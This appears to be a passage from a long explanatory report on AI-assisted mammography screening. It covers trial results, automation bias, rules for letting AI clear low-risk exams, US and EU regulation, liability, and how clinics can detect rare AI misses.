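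The saving from triage is harder to transfer to the United States, where most clinics have no second reader to replace. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg called MASAI an excellent case for replacing one of the two readers in European screening.

### Why trials and experiments disagree

In Nottingham, wrong AI advice cut experienced readers' sensitivity from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit stronger than the evidence of harm, because the harm appears in small or non-randomised studies. That is a fair judgement of the studies' quality, but the same harm could occur in a trial that reports only totals and not be visible in its results, so the two kinds of study may not conflict.

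Much depends on how often the AI misses a cancer that readers would otherwise have found. The Nottingham researchers chose their cases so that the software missed 35% of the cancers. The share is much smaller in routine screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening.

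At that rate, about 34 of the 262 cancers that double reading found in MASAI would have scored below 10. In Nottingham, readers advised by AI missed about 45% of the AI-missed cancers they would have found alone. The same loss in MASAI would mean about 15 more missed cancers. If AI helped readers find 91 others, the net gain would still be the 76 that the trial reported. The real loss would probably be smaller, since examinations that scored 8 or 9 also had marks. Even so, MASAI's results are compatible with substantial harm to the few women whose cancers the software scored low.

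The same version gave its top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Readers had already missed these cancers without AI, so bad advice could do little further harm.

Having two readers for high-risk cases does not explain why MASAI showed no harm. An AI score that is too low can wrongly reassure a reader, and low-scoring examinations had only one reader, so MASAI's rules should, if anything, have made the harm worse.

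The timing of the AI's advice is a more plausible safeguard. Readers in MASAI saw the marks last, and PRAIM's alert could not influence a first reading. But MASAI's readers saw the score from the beginning, and PRAIM's readers saw the "normal" tag from the beginning. In Córdoba, readers saw the marks throughout and still found more cancers. Showing marks late may reduce the harm, but evidently screening can improve without it.

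The make-up of the test sets probably matters too. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases showed cancer, so readers were probably more alert than they would be in a clinic and had more sensitivity to lose. The laboratory figure may therefore overstate the loss in screening, but no trial has measured that loss directly. The experience with CAD is also a reason not to assume that results are always better in screening than in the laboratory.

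PRAIM is close to a field test, because the software scored every examination but only radiologists who used the AI viewer saw its tag. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 in the AI group (20 in 154,891) and one in about 4,300 in the comparison group (25 in 107,164). One would expect this pattern if the tag made readers less careful.

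Other figures suggest that readers had not stopped looking properly. If they had, they should have raised fewer suspicions, but both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, and the AI group recalled slightly more of the women. There were only 45 cancers, and readers chose their own software, so the difference could be due to chance or to differences between the two groups of women. In many cases only one of the two readers had used the AI viewer, which would also have weakened any effect of the tag.

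In Córdoba, the AI rated only one of the 108 cancers as low risk, but that total includes only cancers that readers found with the AI's help. It leaves out any cancer that the AI scored low and both readers then overlooked, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

Harm could also build up slowly. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

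MASAI was poorly suited to detecting a loss of skill in unaided reading, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, double reading would have found fewer cancers and AI support would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this over the trial's 20 months, since double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened in the interim analysis and 5.0 in the full one.

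## Deciding which cases the AI may settle alone

In nearly every screening study described so far, at least one person looked at each mammogram. Readers would save the most work if they no longer had to look at the examinations the AI rates as lowest risk. A programme would then need a rule for choosing those examinations and a rough estimate of how many cancers are among them.

### A rule for leaving an examination unread

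Reading a mammogram is worth the effort if it is likely enough to prevent a missed cancer. Write p for the chance that a woman with a given AI score has cancer, r for the chance that readers would find it, H for the harm of missing it and C for the cost of reading. The rule is to leave the examination unread when

p × r × H < C

H and C have to be in the same unit. Reader time is convenient, with H as the most time the programme would spend to avoid one missed cancer. Suppose it sets H at 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, and two readers take half a minute each, so C is 1 minute. If 1 in 10,000 women with a certain score has cancer, and readers would find 80% of those cancers, then

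0.0001 × 0.8 × 6,000 = 0.48 minutes

That is less than 1 minute, so nobody reads these examinations. At a higher score, where 1 in 2,000 women has cancer, the result is 2.4 minutes, so the programme keeps reading them. The programme stops reading examinations when the risk falls below 1 in 4,800.

In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, about one in 5,800 examinations tagged as normal contained a cancer, and each of two readers spent about 16 seconds per examination, so finding one cancer took roughly 50 hours of reading. A programme that sets H at 100 hours should keep reading these examinations, and one that sets it at 40 should stop.

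C should also include false alarms. The German readers sent about 5% of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference, or nearly 300 for every cancer they found. Counting the time spent on these conferences, and the worry for women who are recalled, strengthens the case for leaving tagged examinations unread.

No trial can measure H, because it is a judgement about how much weight to give a missed cancer. H also varies between cancers, since missing a slow-growing tumour that the next screening will find does less harm than missing an aggressive one. The value of r varies too. If readers would find only one in ten very faint cancers, leaving those scans unread adds few missed cancers.

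### When the score is far too low

Suppose a woman has a conspicuous tumour of a type missing from the software's training data, and the software gives her the same low score as women with a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. The screening programme therefore leaves her mammogram unread. Anyone who looked at the image would put her chance of cancer at, say, 1 in 10, and readers would be 90% likely to catch it.

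0.1 × 0.9 × 6,000 = 540 minutes

Reading her mammogram would have been worth 540 times what it cost. The rule gave the wrong answer because p was 1,000 times too low. A stricter threshold would help only if her score were near it.

The programme might still be right about the group as a whole. If it estimated p by counting cancers among earlier women with the same score, the count already includes some unusual tumours. Among 100,000 such women, ten have cancer and readers would find eight. Leaving all 100,000 women's mammograms unread saves about 1,670 hours, or 208 hours for each cancer readers would have found, which is worthwhile if the programme values finding a cancer at 100 hours of reading. But the missed cancers are in women whose tumours the software scores badly, and it would probably miss the same type of tumour in another woman too.

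With a novel presentation, even the group average can be wrong. Suppose an update to the X-ray machines lowers every score, so that 1 in 3,000 women in the lowest group now has cancer. The calculation now gives 1.6 minutes, so a person should read these examinations, but the programme is still using the old value of p. Because nobody is looking at the images, the first sign of the problem may be interval cancers.

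Showing that a risk is this low also takes a lot of data. If a programme followed 30,000 low-scoring women and found no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Few programmes have 30,000 low-scoring women with implants, for example. Software that detects unfamiliar images could send some of the risky cases to a reader, but not all.

### Using the AI only when it is confident

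Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a form of deferral they call decision-referral. The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1, and the developers set two thresholds. The AI classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious. If the radiologist disagrees with a suspicious classification, a "safety net" warning appears. The radiologist decides everything in between without seeing the AI's assessment.

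They simulated this with 1,193,197 examinations from eight German screening sites. The software learned from six of the sites. The results below are from the other two, which supplied 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the proportions in ordinary screening.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
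| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision-referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision-referral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision-referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than one radiologist, but it improved on the radiologist's results when it decided only the cases it was confident about. This worked because its errors were concentrated in the middle of its scoring range. Its AUC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those it was confident about, where it was also more accurate than the radiologists.

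The combination found more cancers than one radiologist did, but it missed some that the radiologist had found. Of every 1,000 cancers, the radiologist found 872 and the combination found 898. The developers had set the lower threshold on separate data so that 3% of cancers fell below it. If the same was true here, the AI cleared about 30 of the 1,000. To produce a net gain of 26, the safety net must then have recovered up to 56 cancers that the radiologist had missed, depending on how many of those 30 the radiologist had found. The women who benefited had cancers that the AI recognises easily, unlike the women whose cancers were newly missed.

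With the main setting, Leibig and colleagues found no significant fall in sensitivity in any group they defined by breast density, tumour size, type of finding or whether the cancer was invasive. Sensitivity rose by 4.9 percentage points for non-invasive cancers and 2.5 for invasive ones. They did not report results for uncommon types such as mucinous or metaplastic cancer. They also excluded from the tests the 12.3% of examinations that came from less common makes of X-ray machine, where one would most expect unfamiliar images to cause problems.

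The data included only cancers that at least one of two readers had found at screening, so "sensitivity" here means the share of those cancers detected and doesn't account for interval cancers. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. In the later German study, which used a similar pair of thresholds but left no examination unread, radiologists accepted fewer than half. Many of the rejected warnings were no doubt false alarms, but radiologists would also reject some correct ones, which would reduce some of the simulated gain. Vara, which develops the software, paid for the simulation and employs several of its authors.

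The simulation replaced only part of one reader's work, so in a double-reading programme the other reader would still see every mammogram. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system. If it cleared 63% of examinations for each reader, it would save 126 of the 200 readings for every 100 women, compared with 100 if AI replaced one reader entirely. Nobody would then look at the 63 examinations the AI had cleared.

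### Learning when to defer

Fixed thresholds don't account for how accurate the readers are. A system that learns when to defer also uses records of readers' past decisions. It estimates how likely the AI and the reader each are to be wrong about an examination, and passes the case to the reader if the reader's expected error, plus a penalty for the reading, is lower than the AI's.

Two groups of examinations could have the same AI score and the same AI error rate, say 2%. Readers might be wrong about 1% of the first group, perhaps because the breasts are fatty and easy to read, and 4% of the second. A threshold on the score treats both groups the same, but a learned rule that gives all errors equal weight could send the first group to readers and let the AI settle the second. In practice, a missed cancer has to count for much more than a false alarm, or the system will learn to clear almost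 everyone.

The method has the same difficulty with rare cancers as the AI itself. To learn that readers are better than the AI at spotting a certain type, it needs examples of that type, with both the readers' decisions and the eventual diagnosis. The two test sets used by Leibig and colleagues contained 4,463 cancers between them, so a type that makes up 1% of them would supply about 45 examples, and a type absent from the records would supply none.

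Readers' accuracy can also change once the system is in use. Readers would no longer see the examinations the AI settles, so cancer would be more or less common among those that remain, and how often readers see cancer affects the share of cancers they detect. Records from before the system was introduced may therefore be a poor guide to whether the AI or a reader is more likely to be right.

### AITIC and the unread group

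The best prospective evidence comes from AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women screened in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results. The AI system, Transpara 1.7, sorted the examinations by risk. Those it rated low-risk were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

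Because the trial was paired, every examination also went through ordinary double reading, in which the readers worked independently and without AI. Human readers therefore examined even the low-risk group, which the AI strategy would have left without a reader.

| Measure | Double reading | AI strategy | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | 15.2% more (6.6% to 24.4% more) |
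| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | 14.8% more (9.0% to 20.6% more) |
| Radiologists' workload | | | 63.6% lower |

The recall rate failed the trial's non-inferiority test, so the researchers could not rule out an unacceptable increase, although AuntMinnie reported that it had passed. The AI strategy recalled about seven more women for each extra cancer detected, and the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

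*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the gains came from the 17,333 two-dimensional mammograms. On these, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised recalls by 1.3 percentage points. On the 13,968 tomosynthesis examinations, workload fell by 65.5%, but detection and recall rates stayed about the same. A stack of tomosynthesis slices takes longer to read than four flat images, so leaving examinations unread by radiologists may save the most time there.

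In the paired design, two people also read the low-risk examinations that the AI strategy would have left unread, so any cancer they found there counted as a miss for the strategy. The trial's higher detection rate already accounts for these misses. In a randomised trial that left such mammograms unread, the same cancers would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms or the next screening found them.

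These results don't include cancers that the AI rated low-risk and both readers missed. Finding such cancers takes years of follow-up, and AITIC's main outcomes were workload, cancers found and recalls. Follow-up would give a more accurate value of p for the low-risk group because it would count any rare cancers that neither the AI nor the readers recognised.

Even long follow-up could not show whether the AI strategy prevents interval cancers, because every woman went through both strategies. If either one found her cancer, she was presumably treated, so no separate group of women depended on the AI strategy alone. Answering that question requires randomisation, as in the Swedish MASAI trial. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also raises the question of whether finding more cancers will reduce deaths, which would take longer still to establish.

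With roughly 200 cancers found by ordinary double reading, AITIC was also too small to show how the AI strategy handles rare types.

### Clearing cases in Norway and rechecking them in France

In the Norwegian calculation mentioned earlier, if radiologists had read only the high-risk tomosynthesis examinations, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Yao and Chae report that the software's AUC was 0.93 for screening-detected and interval cancers combined. Giving the software a woman's earlier images as well made no significant difference.

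In a programme that finds 60 cancers among 10,000 women, a loss of 2.7% would mean about 1.6 missed cancers among some 7,000 unread examinations, or one in about 4,300. That is a higher rate than among the examinations tagged as normal in Germany. Under the deferral rule, a programme with H at 100 hours would keep reading these examinations if two readers took half a minute each. It could also choose a stricter threshold, which would leave fewer examinations unread and miss fewer cancers.

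In a French study by Tourasse and colleagues, AI checked mammograms that readers had already classified as normal or benign. Used this way, it cannot reduce the number of people who read a woman's mammogram. If it misses a rare cancer, the outcome is the same as it would have been without AI, provided the readers do not become less careful because they know a check will follow.

The check adds reading time because someone has to look again at everything the AI flags. Yao and Chae present the two approaches as complementary. A programme could use both, clearing the lowest-scoring examinations without a reader and rechecking the highest-scoring ones among those that readers had cleared. Even together, the two approaches could miss an unfamiliar cancer that the software scored low, because the first could clear it without a reader and the second would not flag it.

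### Choosing women for an extra MRI scan

AI can also use its score to select some women for extra attention. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an early version, which Dembrower and colleagues tested in 2020 on old mammograms from 547 Swedish women with cancer and 6,817 without. Women with low scores went into a "no radiologist" group. Women with high scores went into a group for further tests, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), if two radiologists had cleared their mammograms.

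A randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital, ScreenTrustMRI, has since tested the second half of that idea. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, explain that their software, AISmartDensity, combines estimates of a woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the mammogram shows suspicious signs. The software can therefore select a woman without detecting a tumour.

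The AI scored the mammograms of 59,354 women, and 4,103 of them had both a negative screening result and a score in the top 6.9%. About a third of those invited agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of the 1,315 participants to an MRI scan, and 559 had one.

The scans found cancer in 36 women, or 64.4 per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 46.8 to 88.1). DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, had found 16.5 per 1,000. Most of the Swedish cancers were invasive, and the median size was 13 mm. After surgery, pathologists classified six as lobular and one as mucinous, so about a fifth were special types. Screening had missed these cancers, so the result is relevant to women with uncommon tumours, but seven cases are too few to show how well the software selects them.

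The main results came out in November 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" over 27 months was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. The term covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Women with MRI also had 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.1 fewer per 1,000 in DENSE.

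Those failure rates correspond to roughly 3 women in one group and 17 in the other. The difference is large, but with so few cases the estimate is imprecise. The rate for the MRI group seems to leave out large tumours that the extra scan found, since at least a quarter of the tumours surgeons removed measured 17 mm or more. The trial did not compare deaths, and some of the researchers had developed the software.

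ScreenTrustMRI lets the AI decide who gets an extra scan, a decision in which its mistakes do less harm. If it scores a woman too high, she has an unnecessary scan and perhaps a biopsy. About half of the 71 women who had a biopsy after the first scan did not have cancer. If it scores a woman too low, she gets the same care as she would have without AI.

If two radiologists each spent ten minutes on an MRI scan, at the trial's detection rate they would find a cancer for about every five hours of reading, compared with about 50 hours for the German examinations tagged as normal. This comparison leaves out the cost of the scanners and their staff, which is the main reason few programmes offer MRI. But a programme with spare scanner time could find more cancers by moving radiologists from low-risk mammograms to the MRI scans of high-risk women.

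### The British trial

The United Kingdom is testing AI while a person still reads every mammogram. The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to its registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025). It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026).

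The trial assigns whole clinic days at random to one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reads the mammogram | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | Two people | None |
| AI as second reader | One person | Reads after the person, looking for missed cancers |
| AI triage | One person if the AI rates the risk low, two if high | Reads first, and the readers know its rating |

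A third expert or a panel reviews any disagreement about whether to recall a woman. In the triage group, they also review any examination with a very high AI score. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, so a weakness in one product would not affect every centre.

If the AI cannot read a woman's mammogram, for instance because she has implants, two people read it as usual. The researchers still count her in the group she was assigned to, so the results will show how each arrangement works for everyone who attends. This could affect many women. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, a British study at NHS Grampian, the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they met its exclusion criteria.

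In the trial, one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women will count as a meaningful gain, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 will be acceptable. AITIC's increase of about seven recalls per 1,000 would exceed that limit. MASAI's increase of about 1.6 would be just under it, before allowing for chance.

The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. The trial's ISRCTN entry lists a final analysis after a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. The researchers will compare results by age, ethnicity and breast density, and record the size, type and grade of the cancers. With about 220,000 women in each group and nine cancers per 1,000, there would be about 20 cases per group of a type that makes up 1% of cancers. That is far more than in any earlier trial, but still only enough to detect a very large difference.

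Women are in the EDITH trial unless they opt out, and they do not learn which group they were in. The trial's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that tests have found the AI "as accurate at finding cancer in a mammogram as a human expert". It also says that AI may lead to more recalls and that at least two people will make the final decision about cancer detection. This accuracy is an average, and the sheet does not mention that the AI may do worse on some kinds of cancer.

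Zhang reports that the NHS will change its screening only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. A good result from EDITH would support using one human reader instead of two for some women. It would not show that a programme can do without the remaining reader, because every group in EDITH has at least one human reader.

### Arguments over unread mammograms

The most practical argument for letting AI settle some examinations without a radiologist is the shortage of radiologists. Yao and Chae note that programmes are inviting more age groups while many regions are short of breast radiologists. A radiologist quoted in Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* expects the time saved to be spent on needle biopsies and working with patients.

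The strategy saves a smaller share of hours than of readings, because the examinations that AI clears are the quickest to read. For 1,000 women, AITIC's strategy would avoid about 1,270 of 2,000 readings. At the German reading times of 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds for the others, this would save about 5.7 of 11.7 hours, or 48%. If each of the seven extra recalls needed half an hour of a radiologist's time, they would use 3.5 of the 5.7 hours saved.

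The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Human error is the other main argument for letting AI decide. In *AI Reads First* (2026), the American physician Robin Blackstone objects to two radiologists who want AI to take over paperwork while people keep reading the images. "But paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did", she writes. She is right that readers miss many cancers, but her main evidence is MASAI, a trial in which a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The trial supports using AI as an adviser and using fewer second readers, but it did not test leaving any examination unread by a radiologist.

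Her argument is stronger for the low-risk group. Readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, and it is extremely rare among these examinations. The chance that a reader would catch one, r, may therefore be well below the 80% in the example above. At 40%, the value of reading halves. A bored reader might still notice a conspicuous, unusual tumour, but radiologists in the American experiment on rare cancers missed some visible tumours during their routine work.

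The main argument for keeping a human reader is that people and software make partly different mistakes. Two readers with different training and habits give an unusual tumour two chances of being found. A single program used across a country gives every woman with that type of tumour the same low score, and may do so again when she is examined three years later. A human reader's miss is more often an oversight that another reader, or the same reader on another day, would not make.

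When no person reads an examination, there is also no one who can explain why a cancer was missed. If two readers clear a mammogram, a reviewer can ask whether a competent person should have seen the tumour. It is less clear what standard applies when the programme decided in advance that no one would look. The AITIC researchers, quoted by AuntMinnie, call for more work on the legal, safety and ethical questions before programmes rely on AI in this way.

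A programme could begin with the women for whom skipping a radiologist's reading carries the least risk. It might require a very low AI score, a familiar make of machine, and breasts that are not dense, and exclude women with implants, previous cancer or symptoms. These conditions would remove several known causes of misleading scores but reduce the saving. They would not protect a woman who meets all of them but has a type of tumour that was absent from the software's training data.

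## Rules for advisory systems and how a clinic can detect their failures

The same product can be an adviser in one country and a decision-maker in another. In the Córdoba trial, Transpara decided low-risk examinations without a radiologist. In the United States, the FDA cleared a later version only as an aid for physicians who still review every mammogram. Whether a system is legally advisory depends on the use its maker may claim for it, but it is advisory in practice only if readers look at the images properly and sometimes overrule it.

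A clinic can check how often its radiologists disagree with the software. German radiologists rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts, so they were clearly judging those cases themselves. They read examinations tagged as normal quickly, which is harder to interpret, but they still sent some of these to a consensus conference. If they stopped sending any, the software would in effect be deciding those cases, whatever its legal status.

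### What US clearance allows

US regulation treats this class of software as an aid and leaves diagnosis and decisions about the patient to the clinician. Saige-Dx, from DeepHealth, is a typical example. The FDA cleared its latest version in June 2026 for physicians to consult while reading screening tomosynthesis exams. They must still review the whole mammogram and should not base a decision on the software's output alone.

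The FDA's summaries describe the intended patients of four products as follows.

| Software | Intended patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| Saige-Dx 3.1.0 (2024) | Women aged 35 or over at screening | Reviews every mammogram |
| Saige-Dx (2026) | Women from a screening population | Reviews every mammogram |
| Transpara 2.1.0 | Women at screening | Reviews every mammogram |
| MammoScreen 4 | Women having a mammogram | Sole decision-maker |
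| Genius AI Detection 2.0 | Women with or without symptoms | Confirms or dismisses each finding |

These descriptions exclude patients mainly by implication. None of them covers men, and those for Saige-Dx and Transpara also do not cover women who come to a clinic with a lump.

The evidence for women with implants is less clear. DeepHealth tested Saige-Dx 3.1.0 on women with implants and women with one breast, but the FDA summary reports only that the software met its targets. According to the FDA, Hologic's Genius AI Detection 2.0 located 76% of 132 cancers (95% confidence interval 68% to 84%) in a test of 480 women with implants, with a specificity of 67%. A third of the women without cancer therefore had a false alarm. The rate might be lower in screening, because about a third of them had a benign abnormality that had needed a biopsy. Hologic had no matched images of women without implants,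 so the test can't show how much implants affect the software's accuracy.

The approved reading order also varies, even within one company. Lunit's INSIGHT MMG must be used only after the physician's first reading, while its tomosynthesis software, INSIGHT DBT, is for use during the reading. Transpara's users can consult it before, during or after their own reading.

US rules require the software's label to describe the intended patients and the situations in which the software may fail, according to *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)*, the consulting firm Innolitics' page on that product's clearance. These warnings help with known weaknesses such as poor image quality, but a maker cannot warn about a type of cancer on which it has never tested the software.

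### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices such as mammography software. Article 14 requires makers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

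Article 14 names automation bias. Makers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system provides recommendations for a person to decide on. This covers advisory use in breast screening, but awareness is a modest requirement. The article sets no measure of whether oversight works, such as the share of the AI's errors that readers correct. A maker might try to comply with a warning and some training, but the experiments described earlier do not show how long a warning's effect lasts.

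The duty does not yet bind medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, states that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14 and the hospitals' duties.

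What the duty requires could also change before 2028. Medical software will come under both the AI Act and the existing law on medical devices, and the European Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the older law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this power and notes that the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations. The amendment did not do the same for medical devices.

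### What European bodies recommend

European bodies disagree about whether AI can take over part of a second reader's work. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing double reading with one reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of "very low certainty". The Commission's experts are more confident about the older comparison without AI, in which they favour two readers over one with moderate certainty.

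| Body | AI supporting two readers | AI with one reader |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Suggested | Suggested against |
| European Society of Breast Imaging | Optional aid | Could at least partly replace a reader, with close monitoring |
| Ten Italian scientific societies | Two readers for high-risk examinations | One reader for low-risk examinations |
| German screening programme | Not encouraged | Not accepted |

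The German position comes from Christiane Kuhl, president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging, in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*. She also calls reading hundreds of mammograms without finding a cancer "an inhuman task", so she evidently sees the case for giving readers help.

The society's own recommendations, by Schiaffino and colleagues, cite early results from MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In July 2026, more than five months after MASAI's interval cancer results came out, the Commission's guidelines still advised against single reading with AI. Most women in MASAI's AI group had a single reader, so a programme that copied the trial would go against the Commission's advice for most women.

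None of these positions supports leaving examinations unread in routine screening. Schiaffino and colleagues would make strong recommendations only for tools that reach the last of the World Health Organization's four phases of evidence, which requires continuous monitoring after a product is on the market. They say programmes introducing AI should track recalls, biopsies and cancers found, though these totals can hide a failure on a rare type of cancer.

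### Liability for following or overruling the AI

Schiaffino and colleagues hold the radiologist responsible for the final interpretation unless the AI works on its own, and they do not say who is responsible in that case. They also say that a radiologist who overrules the AI need not say so in the report. A court might disagree, especially if a woman's cancer was in the spot the software had marked.

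To test how jurors might react, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. The size of the effect may differ in a real breast cancer lawsuit, because the study did not include mammograms, expert witnesses or jury deliberation.

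If radiologists expect this reaction, they have a reason to recall women whose mammograms have a doubtful mark. They have no similar reason to search harder when the software marks nothing, which is when they are most likely to miss an unfamiliar cancer. Clinics also need a record of rejected marks to find out where the software or radiologists go wrong, but fear of lawsuits could discourage them from keeping one, because a patient's lawyer could ask for it.

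### Why one clinic cannot see a rare failure

A clinic that reads 20,000 examinations a year finds 120 cancers if the rate is 6 per 1,000. A cancer type that makes up 1% of them appears 1.2 times a year on average, and in about three years out of ten it doesn't appear at all. Collecting 20 cases takes nearly 17 years, and the software will have changed many times by then.

Even 20 cases would settle little. Suppose the software flagged 16 of them, or 80%. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

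[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the result is 0.752 ± 0.168, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The first figure would be alarming and the second excellent.

An individual reader's experience is even less informative. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a reader interpret between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, which would include 21 to 66 cancers at the same rate. The reader would see a cancer type that makes up 1% of cases about once every one and a half to five years.

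The clinic's overall figures don't help either. If the software normally flags 85% of cancers, it will flag about 102 of the 120, but chance alone can vary the yearly number from about 94 to 110. One more missed cancer of a rare type would be too small a change to distinguish from that variation.

It is easier to notice when the software misses every case of a type than when it misses only some. If its true miss rate were 15%, it would miss three out of three cases of a given type only about once in 300 times, so a clinic could become suspicious after two or three years. But a clinic watching 30 types this way would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false alert, so it would need to look for more cases elsewhere before drawing a conclusion.

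Broad failures show up much sooner. The clinic reads about 385 examinations a week, so if the software gives its top score to a tenth of them, about 38 receive it each week. If an update to the X-ray machines lowered all the scores and halved that number to 19, the clinic could notice within a week or two, without waiting to learn who has cancer, because chance rarely takes the number below about 27. Tracking the scores requires few resources and would catch the kind of shift that may explain the low sensitivity at Emory, but it would not detect a rare tumour that had always scored low.

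### Recording disagreements

The quickest way to find individual cancers the AI missed is to keep the software's score and marks for every examination and compare them with later biopsy results. The German screening study did this on a large scale and so identified the cancers among examinations the software had tagged as normal.

If the system missed 15% of the cancers found at the 20,000-examination clinic, there would be 18 missed cases a year to review. A radiologist could review them in an afternoon and might notice, for example, that several of the cancers were against the chest wall. This is the error audit described earlier, applied to a clinic's own patients.

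A cancer that the AI missed enters the record only if a reader found it, which is a serious limitation. If readers clear more women with these cancers because the software flagged nothing, the record will show fewer AI misses and the software will seem to be improving. Saving each reader's opinion before the AI's output appears would reduce this problem. The clinic could then count how often readers withdraw a correct suspicion, as researchers did in the Karolinska experiment. This works with software that readers consult after a first reading, but not with marks that are visible from the start.

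The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their activity automatically. Hospitals must keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for breast screening, because in England an interval cancer can appear almost three years after the mammogram. Reviewers could not tell whether the software had marked the cancer on that mammogram if the log were gone.

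### Reviewing interval cancers

Interval cancers reveal some of the cases that both the software and the readers missed. At the English rate of 3 per 1,000, the same clinic would have about 60 interval cancers for each year of screening. If the proportions matched those in English reviews, about eight would have shown very subtle signs on the earlier mammogram and four would have shown signs that most readers should have caught.

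For those 12, the stored output can show what went wrong. If the software marked the tumour and the reader dismissed the mark, readers may need training or the marks may need to be clearer. If the software marked nothing, the cancer belongs on the list of AI misses. If it marked a harmless spot elsewhere, the mark may have distracted the reader. Reviewers should judge the images before they see any of this information, to avoid hindsight bias.

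The main drawback is delay. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared on 31 January 2026 (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026), about three years after the trial's last screening. A clinic could easily have updated its AI software in that time.

### Pooling cases and reporting them by group

A national programme collects rare cases much faster than a clinic does. Screening in England finds over 19,000 cancers a year, so a type that makes up 1% of them would reach 20 cases in five or six weeks. To use these cases, the programme would need to link each cancer's pathology report to the AI score and to the product and version that produced it. If clinics use several products, or update them at different times, there are fewer cases for each version.

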